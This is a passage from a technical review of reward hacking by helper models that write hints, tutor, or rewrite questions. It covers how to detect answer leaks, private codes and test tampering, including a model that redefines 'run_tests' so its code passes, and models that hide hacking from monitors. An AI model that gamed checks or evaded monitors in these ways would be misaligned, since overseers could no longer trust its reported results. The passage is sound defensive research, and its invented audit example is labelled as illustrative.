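A reader that sees only the hint can find answers that a text search would miss. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, developed a version of this test for explanations of a model's outputs. A second model tries to predict the output from the question alone, from the question and explanation together, and from the explanation alone. If it succeeds with the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. Hase and colleagues then calculate how much explanations help in each group and average the two figures:

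$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 hints leak the answer and raise the success rate by 40 points, while the other 20 raise it by 5. The ordinary average gain is 33 points, and the adjusted average, which weights the two groups equally, is 22.5. For a developer who wants hints that don't give away answers, the 5-point gain may be the most useful figure.

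An explanation can leak the answer and still be good. By this test, about 85% of human explanations leaked in one dataset and 97% in another, because it is hard to explain why an answer is right without giving it away. The test also counts lucky guesses as leaks, so with four options, a reader that guesses at random will flag a quarter of harmless hints.

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found two further problems when they asked language models to predict how a classifier would label texts. With no explanations or examples, the models still correctly predicted more than 70% of the labels on several datasets, apparently by classifying the texts themselves. When the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", an "explanation" that only revealed the real class name scored higher than every genuine explanation method.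 They recommend including such a deliberate leak in the comparison. For helpers, it would also show whether the reader can recognize a leak.

### New solvers and new problems

Another test is whether the helper also raises the score of a solver it wasn't trained with. Caddie's results showed that such a gain is good evidence against a private code but not against leaks. Labiad and colleagues' helper passed this test. With its help, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved 34.3% of problems, up from 26.2%.

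Problems that the helper can't solve are a better test for leaks, because the helper has no correct answer to pass on if it also can't see the reference solution. Developers can find such problems by having the helper attempt each candidate many times and keeping those it always gets wrong. The selection will be imperfect, though. Labiad and colleagues' solver had failed every problem in their test set 128 times, yet it solved 19% of them in another 128 attempts.

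If the solver is a student, the new problems should need the same method as the old ones, as in Macina and colleagues' test. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), four language models acted as teachers, interrupting a smaller model's reasoning with advice. On problems where a teacher stepped in, the student's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. The student then tried new, related problems with the whole assisted episode in its prompt. Its score changed by −2 points in mathematics, −4 in debugging and +4 on brain teasers, compared with when it saw no earlier material. When the prompt held only the original problem and the student's own unassisted attempt, the changes were −1, −3 and +3, so the teachers' advice added almost nothing. However, with 100 new problems in each subject, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit of a few points.

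### The audit of Test-Time Hinting

Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short hints for multiple-choice questions about images. The hints raised the accuracy of three commercial models by 3.75 to 7.69 points on 1,145 test questions. The helper learned first from example hints written by GPT-5, which could see the correct answers, and then from the three models' results. Either stage could have taught it to leak the answers in its hints, so Hou and colleagues checked for this in three ways.

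First, another copy of GPT-5 edited the example hints. It required changes to 8.4% of first proposals, and the researchers discarded the 2.6% of hints that still broke a rule at the end. The rules also banned expressions of certainty and unnecessary reasoning, so these figures aren't leak rates. The editing also happened before reinforcement learning, so it can't show what the helper learned to write afterwards.

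Second, the researchers read 100 randomly chosen hints from the trained helper, along with the questions and options. None revealed or implied the correct answer. If 3% of all hints leaked the answer, a sample of 100 would contain no leaks only about 5% of the time, so the true rate is probably below 3%. A more demanding check would be to read the hints that turned a wrong answer into a right one, because any leaks that raised the score would be among them. For GPT-5 Nano, there were about 82 such hints.

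Third, they trained small text models, called probes, to pick the correct option without seeing the image or the question. One set of probes saw only the four options, and another also saw the hint. The simplest probe put a linear classifier on top of a fixed text encoder, the second used a small neural network instead, and the third also trained the encoder. The table gives their accuracy in percent, with 95% confidence intervals, where guessing would give 25%.

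| Probe | Options only | With hints for Claude 4.5 Haiku | With hints for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | With hints for GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 24.56 (22.03–27.10) | 22.38 (20.02–24.83) | 23.69 (21.24–26.14) | 26.14 (23.60–28.67) |
| Small network | 25.67 (23.25–28.09) | 23.60 (20.86–26.34) | 23.43 (20.89–25.99) | 23.51 (20.98–26.08) |
| Trained encoder | 27.36 (24.56–30.19) | 28.55 (22.09–37.76) | 23.86 (21.53–26.22) | 30.48 (22.90–37.33) |

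The hints never significantly improved a probe's accuracy. This is good evidence that they didn't contain a simple code for the position of the correct option, such as a particular opening word for option A, because the probes were trained on thousands of hints and could have learned such a code.

The result is weaker evidence against ordinary leaks. Two of the strongest probe's intervals extend past 37%. If one hint in seven stated the answer and the probe detected all of those hints, its accuracy would rise from 27% to about 38%, just above the upper ends of those intervals. Leaks in even 8% of hints could produce the whole gain if they fell on questions the solver would otherwise get wrong.

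The probes may also have been too weak to detect a leak. The two simpler ones receive the hint and options as a single list of 384 numbers. Even if a hint said "They are visitors", they would have to work out from those numbers which option was "visitors". Hou and colleagues don't report testing the probes on hints with planted answers, which would have shown whether they could detect a leak.

The published examples give some reason to doubt the probes. In one, the solver had mistaken three visitors in a fire engine for firefighters, and the hint began "Firefighters vs visitors". All three examples start by contrasting the correct option with the solver's wrong answer. If most hints did this, a reader could reach about 50% accuracy by guessing between the two. But successful examples may be unusual, so the probes' low accuracy could mean either that most hints don't narrow the choice this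 way or that the probes couldn't use the contrast.

Language models can check far more hints than people can, but their verdicts need checking too. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), a judge model found leaks in no more than 5% of teachers' messages, and the rates were lowest for teachers that had seen neither the answer nor the solution. In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, a judge given two versions of its instructions reached the same verdict on 97.83% of one set of 1,200 hints. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.527, where 1 is perfect. When leaks are rare, two judges can agree on nearly every hint and still disagree about many of the leaks.

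### How much reasoning the solver needs

Another way to detect a leaked answer is to measure how early the solver can give it. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In mathematics, the prompt began with the correct answer, which looked like a problem number. In programming, the prompt contained the solution and an instruction not to use it. Other runs had a faulty grader that accepted any negative number in mathematics and any program containing the word "else".

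The researchers used counterfactual tests to find which successes depended on a loophole. They replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and counted a success as hacking if the model then failed. For the faulty graders, they regraded the same response with the loophole removed.

Unlike these tests, Wang and colleagues' other measure, TRACE, doesn't require knowing what the loophole is. They cut off the model's written reasoning at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record the average reward at each point. The TRACE score is the area under the resulting curve. If the success rate rises evenly from 0 to 100% as the model sees more of its reasoning, the area is 0.5. If the rate is 90% throughout, the area is 0.9, which suggests that the model hardly needed the reasoning. A response counts as hacking if its TRACE score is higher than the model's average before training.

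TRACE detected cheating more accurately than a larger language model that read the full reasoning and looked for signs of it. Both were measured by F1, which is 1 when a detector makes no mistakes. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, TRACE came close to 1.0 in mathematics, while the larger model levelled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model below 0.1. When only about a quarter of the mathematics problems contained leaked answers, TRACE's score still soon rose above 0.8.

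In one experiment, Wang and colleagues disguised answers as short calculations, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12. The model took longer to exploit these, but its reward eventually came close to 1.0.

Results from both methods need a different interpretation when they are used to test a helper. Wang and colleagues' models were supposed to ignore the leaked answer, whereas a solver is supposed to use a hint. A solver that fails after a wrong hint may have copied a stated answer or worked through a mistaken method. An early correct answer is also ambiguous, because a hint such as "The first n odd numbers sum to n²" lets a solver answer the odd-number question almost at once and also teaches the rule. Hint reliance has a similar weakness, since good advice can raise it too.

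Helpers are easier to test in one respect, because if the solver's weights are fixed, any lasting rise in its TRACE score on the same problems must come from the helper's text. Developers can compare the solver's score with no hints, with the untrained helper's hints, and with the trained helper's.

Teo and colleagues ran the most extreme version of this test by making the student answer immediately after the teacher's message. The net improvement in debugging was 24 points, compared with 17 when the student could keep reasoning. They suggest that many messages contained the solution or made it obvious. On 30 brain teasers, 14.2% of the language models' messages revealed the full solution and another 45.1% came close. For human teachers, the figures were 5.4% and 29.7%.

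### An audit of three helpers

In this invented audit, three helpers see the reference solutions to 500 four-option questions and write hints for them. Helper A suggests useful methods. Helper B states the answer in half of its hints and offers only encouragement in the rest. Helper C also reveals half of the answers, but it uses the "Consider" and "Recall" code described earlier, extended to four options. Its solver learned the code during training.

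Each solver alone answers 50% of the questions correctly. With B or C, it correctly answers all the questions whose hints give away the answer and half of the rest, so its expected score is 75%.

| Test | No hint | A: useful | B: leaking | C: code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with hints | 50% | 74% | 76% | 75% |
| Words shuffled | 50% | 64% | 75% | 50% |
| Hints from other questions | 50% | 51% | 50% | 38% |
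| Stated answers deleted | 50% | 74% | 50% | 75% |
| Blind reader that sees the options | 25% | 30% | 63% | 25% |
| Blind reader trained on the helper's hints | 25% | 32% | 63% | 63% |
| New solver | 50% | 71% | 75% | 50% |
| Questions the helper can't solve, no solution shown | 30% | 38% | 15% | 15% |
| Helper given a wrong solution: solver gives its answer | 17% | 27% | 58% | 58% |
| Leaks that people find in 100 hints | – | 0 | 50 | 0 |

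The standard error of a score p on n questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about 2.2 points at 50% and 1.9 points at 75% when n = 500. The three scores with hints are therefore too close to rank the helpers. Two independent scores near 50% have to differ by about 6 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Using the same questions in both conditions usually makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, on 500 questions, 60 answers change from wrong to right and 40 change from right to wrong. The net gain is 4 points, and its standard error is about √100/500, or 2 points, compared with 3.2 points for two independent samples.

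Deleting the stated answers from the hints exposes B, and switching to a new solver exposes C. If the solver gets hints that C wrote for other questions, it does worse than with no hints, because those hints contain code words for the wrong options. Giving the helper a wrong solution catches both B and C, even if the developer doesn't know that a code exists. In this test, A also leads the solver to the wrong answer more often than usual, because a method taken from a wrong solution is often a bad one. Editing the finished hint by hand would catch only B.

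Leaks may be much rarer in practice. If B stated the answer in only 10% of its hints, the leaks would add 5 points to the score, and the deletion test might not detect the difference. People reading 100 hints would still expect to find about ten leaks.

### When to run the tests

Testing only at the end of training can't show when a problem began or which earlier version was free of it. In the hint-leaking example, halving the KL penalty made leaks about four times as common, so a helper could change a great deal between two widely spaced checks. Wang and colleagues tracked their models during training and found that TRACE scores rose sharply as hacking began. Reasoning length and KL divergence changed similarly whether or not a model was hacking, so neither could replace TRACE.

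Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Eight tests at ten checkpoints make 80 comparisons, and with a 5% false-alarm rate about four would look significant even if nothing had changed. A surprising result is worth repeating on new problems before anyone stops a training run because of it.

If a test becomes part of the reward, training favors any output that passes, including one with a leak the test can't detect. A penalty for stated answers could teach B to reword them, and a penalty based on a blind reader could favor a code like C's. Wang and colleagues expect that penalizing a high TRACE score would produce models that hack only once their reasoning is complete, but they haven't tested this. They cite earlier work in which models learned to hide their hacking when the reward included a monitor's verdict.

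Choosing a checkpoint by its test results also optimises for those tests, though more mildly than training does. A developer who picks the best of 20 checkpoints this way needs at least one test, and a set of problems, that played no part in the choice.

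## Changing the reward and limiting the training

A developer whose helper gives away answers can penalize the leaks, train with other solvers or judges, or limit how far training goes. None of these blocks every way the helper can raise the score without improving the task.

### Penalizing a predictable answer

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite questions for solvers whose weights stay fixed. The rewriter doesn't see the answers, but it can often work them out. The method, ReQueR, uses the reward

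$$R = R_{\text{acc}} - \lambda R_{\text{leak}}$$

where R_acc is 1 if the solver answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. R_leak is 1 if the rewrite makes the correct answer much easier for a judge model to predict. The judge doesn't reason first. It reads a question q and gives the probability of the correct answer y*, which has L tokens, and this probability determines the perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid q) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{L}\log P(y^* \mid q)\right)$$

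For a one-token answer, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability, so a probability of 2% gives a perplexity of 50. With x as the original question and x′ as the rewrite, the penalty applies when

$$\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y^* \mid x') + \epsilon} > \tau$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Zhou and colleagues set τ = 5 and λ = 1, so a right answer after a detected leak earns 0, the same as a wrong answer after a rewrite with no leak.

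Suppose the judge treats 10,000 as one token and gives it a probability of 2% when it reads the odd-number question. This probability and the others below are invented.

| Rewritten question | Probability of 10,000 | Perplexity | Ratio | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 199. | 4% | 25 | 2 | No |
| Add the first 100 odd numbers, using the rule that the first n sum to n². | 40% | 2.5 | 20 | Yes |
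| Add the first 100 odd numbers, which come to 10,000. | 98% | 1.02 | 49 | Yes |

The penalty can miss rewrites that state the answer. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so the ratio can't exceed the original question's perplexity. If the judge already gives the answer a probability above 20%, the ratio can't get high enough to trigger the penalty. On four-option questions, a judge that gives each option equal probability starts at a perplexity of 4, so the penalty would never apply. ReQueR trained on mathematics problems without options, but a developer who used the method for multiple-choice questions would need a much lower threshold.

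### Does good help make the answer predictable?

Good help raises the solver's success rate, so it makes the right answer more probable. The penalty for good help can be small only because the judge has to answer immediately. Advice that helps only after several more steps of reasoning barely changes the judge's prediction, while advice that leaves only a short calculation changes it a lot. The penalty for the rule about n² in the table above is therefore similar to the penalty for stating the answer, even though the rule is useful to a student.

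ReQueR's published rewrites include similar help. One question asks for the sum of the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200, and its rewrite asks for the sum of a series from 102 to 198 in steps of 3. The rewrite supplies the endpoints, but the solver still has to compute the sum.

Zhou and colleagues tested the ratio on a mixture of honest rewrites and rewrites into which they had inserted a leak.

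| Threshold τ | Share of flagged rewrites that leaked | Share of leaks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 82.8% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 94.7% | 89.1% |
| 4 | 96.7% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 98.1% | 50.2% |

At the chosen threshold of 5, the ratio caught 86.8% of the leaks. It also caught paraphrases, such as "The answer equals 2³ − 1" for an answer of 7. Training against a detector can also teach a model to avoid detection.

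A strict threshold seems to have reduced solvers' scores very little. Solvers averaged between 66.70% and 67.55% with rewriters trained at thresholds of 2, 3, 5 and 7, and there was no clear trend. Either the penalty rarely applied to useful rewrites or the rewriter learned other ways to help.

### Training with several solvers

ReQueR's other safeguard is a pool of three Qwen solvers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each training question is assigned to one solver at a time. If all eight rewrites of a question fail, the question moves to a stronger solver for the next pass, and if all eight succeed, it moves to a weaker one. The table gives average scores on two mathematics tests, in percent.

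| Rewriter | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 56.7 | 79.2 |
| Full ReQueR | 58.0 | 62.9 | 84.2 |
| Without the leak penalty | 56.6 | 61.7 | 82.5 |
| Without the solver pool | 53.5 | 58.2 | 80.7 |

Without the penalty, accuracy rose faster at first and then declined, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the rewriter leaking answers. This is plausible, because a rewriter that inserts its own answers also passes on its mistakes. But the final scores were only 1.2 to 1.7 points lower without the penalty, and they measure the solver's accuracy with the rewriter's help, so we can't tell from them how much the penalty reduced leaking.

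Removing the pool lowered scores by 3.5 to 4.6 points, but another of the paper's experiments suggests a smaller effect. Rewriters trained with a single solver raised the average score of three larger solvers from 67.12% to between 69.66% and 69.99%, and training with the pool raised it to 70.79%. So most of what a rewriter learned from one solver worked on others. Some of the pool's advantage may also come from keeping both successes and failures in each group, since GRPO learns nothing from a group that has only one or the other.

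Training with a pool of solvers relies on the solvers having different quirks. Replacing the smallest Qwen model with a Llama model changed the average by only 0.27 points, so quirks shared by the Qwen family probably mattered little here. A pool does not protect against a helper that states the answer.

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty has to outweigh the reward a model gets from the shortcut when it isn't caught. In one experiment that illustrates this, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems without a helper. They graded each solution by calling a function named "run_tests". The prompt mentioned the name, and the model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. It almost never did this before training, but learned to within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, its solutions passed its own tests but failed the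 real ones on 79% of problems.

The researchers then added monitors that flagged such solutions. They either subtracted a penalty from the reward for flagged solutions or removed them from training, and ran each version three times.

| Remedy | Monitor | Hacking after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79% |
| Penalty | Always right | About 0% |
| Discarding | Always right | 0.9% |
| Penalty | Right 90% of the time | 15% on average, from one bad run |
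| Penalty | Classifier reading the model's internal activity | 0% |
| Discarding | Same classifier | One run of three learned to hack |
| Discarding | Language model | Two runs of three learned to hack |

The researchers also tried inoculation prompting, where the training prompt encourages the hack and that encouragement is removed afterwards. The results varied widely between runs. Inaccurate monitors made the model worse at programming because they flagged legitimate solutions, and penalizing flagged solutions hurt its programming somewhat more than discarding them did.

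The run with the 90% monitor went badly because a hack still earned more on average than an honest failure. An accepted solution earned 3 points plus 0.5 for its format, and the penalty was 3. A hack therefore earned 0.5 the nine times in ten that the monitor caught it and 3.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.8, while an honest failure earned 0.5. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the hack's average to −0.1, but it would also have punished honest solutions more when the monitor wrongly flagged them.

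The same calculation applies to ReQueR. If a leak always produces a right answer and the penalty catches 86.8% of leaks, a leak earns 0.13 on average. An honest rewrite that works half the time earns more than that, but on a question where honest rewrites always fail, they earn 0 and a leak earns more. Setting λ above 1.15 would remove this advantage.

The hacking rates carry over less well to helpers, because a hint can give away a little or a lot, whereas a program either replaces the tests or doesn't. Discarding looks especially weak for helpers, because hints that almost state the answer are still rewarded.

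### Every added term is a new proxy

A leak penalty measures a change in predictability, which is a proxy for leaking. The ETH tutor's penalty and HiLL's reliance weight are also proxies. Each can fail in the same ways as the original score, so designers have to check it against the target too.

Averaging several judges can make such a term more reliable. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

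$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

If the correlation between judges' errors is ρ = 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two. Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal errors they all share, such as overrating essays that claim expert review. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores can't identify such an error without outside evidence of quality or further assumptions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has a more favorable result, proving why averaging reward models from different training runs reduces reward hacking, though the benefit depends on the average being close to the true reward.

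Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school mathematics by asking a judge model "Is the answer correct?" and rewarding a high probability of "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had filled its solutions with assurances that the answer had to be correct. Averaging four judges from different model families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

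This evidence applies directly to a helper, such as a tutor, whose reward includes a judge's opinion. An exact grader leaves no judging error to average out, but using several solvers plays a role similar to using several judges. Stating the answer resembles an error that all the judges share, because it raises every solver's score.

### Staying close to the starting model

A KL penalty discourages any large change in the helper, good or bad. It can't remove a fault that the starting model already has. The untrained ETH tutor often leaked answers, so keeping the trained tutor close to it would have preserved many leaks.

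The penalty also assumes that the score and the target go together near the start. *Correlated Proxies* makes this precise by requiring a positive correlation r between the proxy and the true reward, measured on the base policy's own behavior. Under that condition it proves

$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

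where each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of the distance between two distributions.

In the earlier example with equal shares of confusing, useful and leaking hints, r is about 0.35. At the edge of the triangle, where no confusing hints remain, the formula guarantees a gain in later ability of at least 1.6 percentage points, and the actual gain is 3.0. At the end, when every hint leaks, the formula no longer guarantees a gain, and later ability is 1.7 points below its starting level. In the example with only useful and leaking hints, r is −1 because the hint with the higher score always teaches less. The theorem then doesn't apply, and the best penalty is one strong enough to prevent any change. Designers can check for this before training by measuring the target on a sample of the untrained helper's hints.

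The choice of distance measure matters when the fault is rare at first. If leaks go from 2% of hints to all of them, the KL divergence is 3.9 nats and χ² is 49. If they start at 0.1%, the values are 6.9 nats and 999. A χ² penalty therefore penalizes the growth of very rare outputs much more strongly than a KL penalty does.

*Correlated Proxies* also recommends penalizing changes in the situations a policy reaches, as well as changes in its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The table gives true rewards, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

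| Training | Traffic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | Same as on actions |

The two kinds of χ² penalty are identical for a chatbot that writes one reply or a helper that writes one hint. They differ for a tutor or an agent's adviser, whose small changes can add up over many turns, so this result is most relevant to those helpers. The benefit in practice will probably be smaller, because these figures come from the best of several penalty strengths for each method, and finding the best one required the true reward.

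In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. In five environments, this gave better worst-case results than the penalty from *Correlated Proxies*. Designers still have to supply the correlation, and the method cannot detect faults in behavior that the base policy never shows.

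### Stopping early and using fresh data

Early stopping works if the target rises before it falls and the developer measures it on held-out problems. Stopping early could have prevented the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts saw, though they point out that it leaves the weakness in place. Their target was accuracy, which is easy to measure. If the helper is meant to teach, the developer has to test students without hints. When every gain in the score comes from leaks, as in the two-hint example, it is best not to train on that score at all.

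Limiting how often a model trains on the same data can help too. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) used a 3-billion-parameter model as the truth, trained a smaller, imperfect teacher on its outputs, and trained a student to imitate the teacher. Over 50 passes through a fixed set of the teacher's responses, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, even on new prompts, but after a while it moved away from the truth. It didn't move away during the first one to three passes, or when the teacher or student wrote new responses for each pass.

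The variety of the data also mattered. Using fewer prompts for the same total number of responses made the problem worse, and generating two or three responses to every prompt reduced it. Tiapkin and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be measured without the ground truth. With fresh data, the distance to the teacher fell in a straight line on a log-log plot against training time. With fixed data, it departed from that line at about the time the problem began.

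These findings apply most directly to students that train repeatedly on a helper's stored explanations, as Sakana AI's students do. They are less relevant to training the helper, because GRPO already generates fresh outputs at every step. If Zhou and colleagues are right about the decline, ReQueR's rewriter leaked even so without the penalty. More varied questions would discourage a trick that works on only a few of them, but stating the answer works on any question the helper can solve.

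### Paying for the target

Designers can also reward the target itself or something much closer to it, as SOAR does by measuring students' improvement. The main obstacle is the resources this requires.

In the two-hint example, a useful hint and a leak differ by 48 points in the score with help but by 15 points in later ability. To tell the two hints apart by two standard errors, a designer needs about 5 attempts per hint for the score and about 80 for later ability. ReQueR's training used 2,048 questions, eight rewrites of each and six passes, or about 98,000 solver attempts. With 80 attempts per rewrite, the same training would need nearly 8 million attempts. Training doesn't have to distinguish every pair reliably, since errors average out over many updates, but using fewer attempts makes the rewards noisier, which requires more updates or larger batches.

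Designers can reduce the work by measuring the target only some of the time. When Rentschler and Roberts showed their judge the true answer for 10% of the training questions, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. This may not work as well for helpers. In the two-hint example, if designers rewarded later ability on a random share of questions and the score with help on the rest, useful hints would earn more reward than leaks only if that share exceeded 76%.

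The difference may come from the form of the reward. Rentschler and Roberts used the logarithm of the judge's probability, which can become extremely negative when the judge identifies an answer as wrong, so a few such cases can outweigh many small gains. Designers of helpers could also give the target extra weight, but this would amplify its noise. If the weight applied to a whole group of hints, GRPO's rescaling, which Rentschler and Roberts left out, would also cancel it.

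Lasting learning also takes time to measure. If each update required testing real pupils one week after the lesson, the 125 updates that trained Sakana AI's teacher model would take more than two years.
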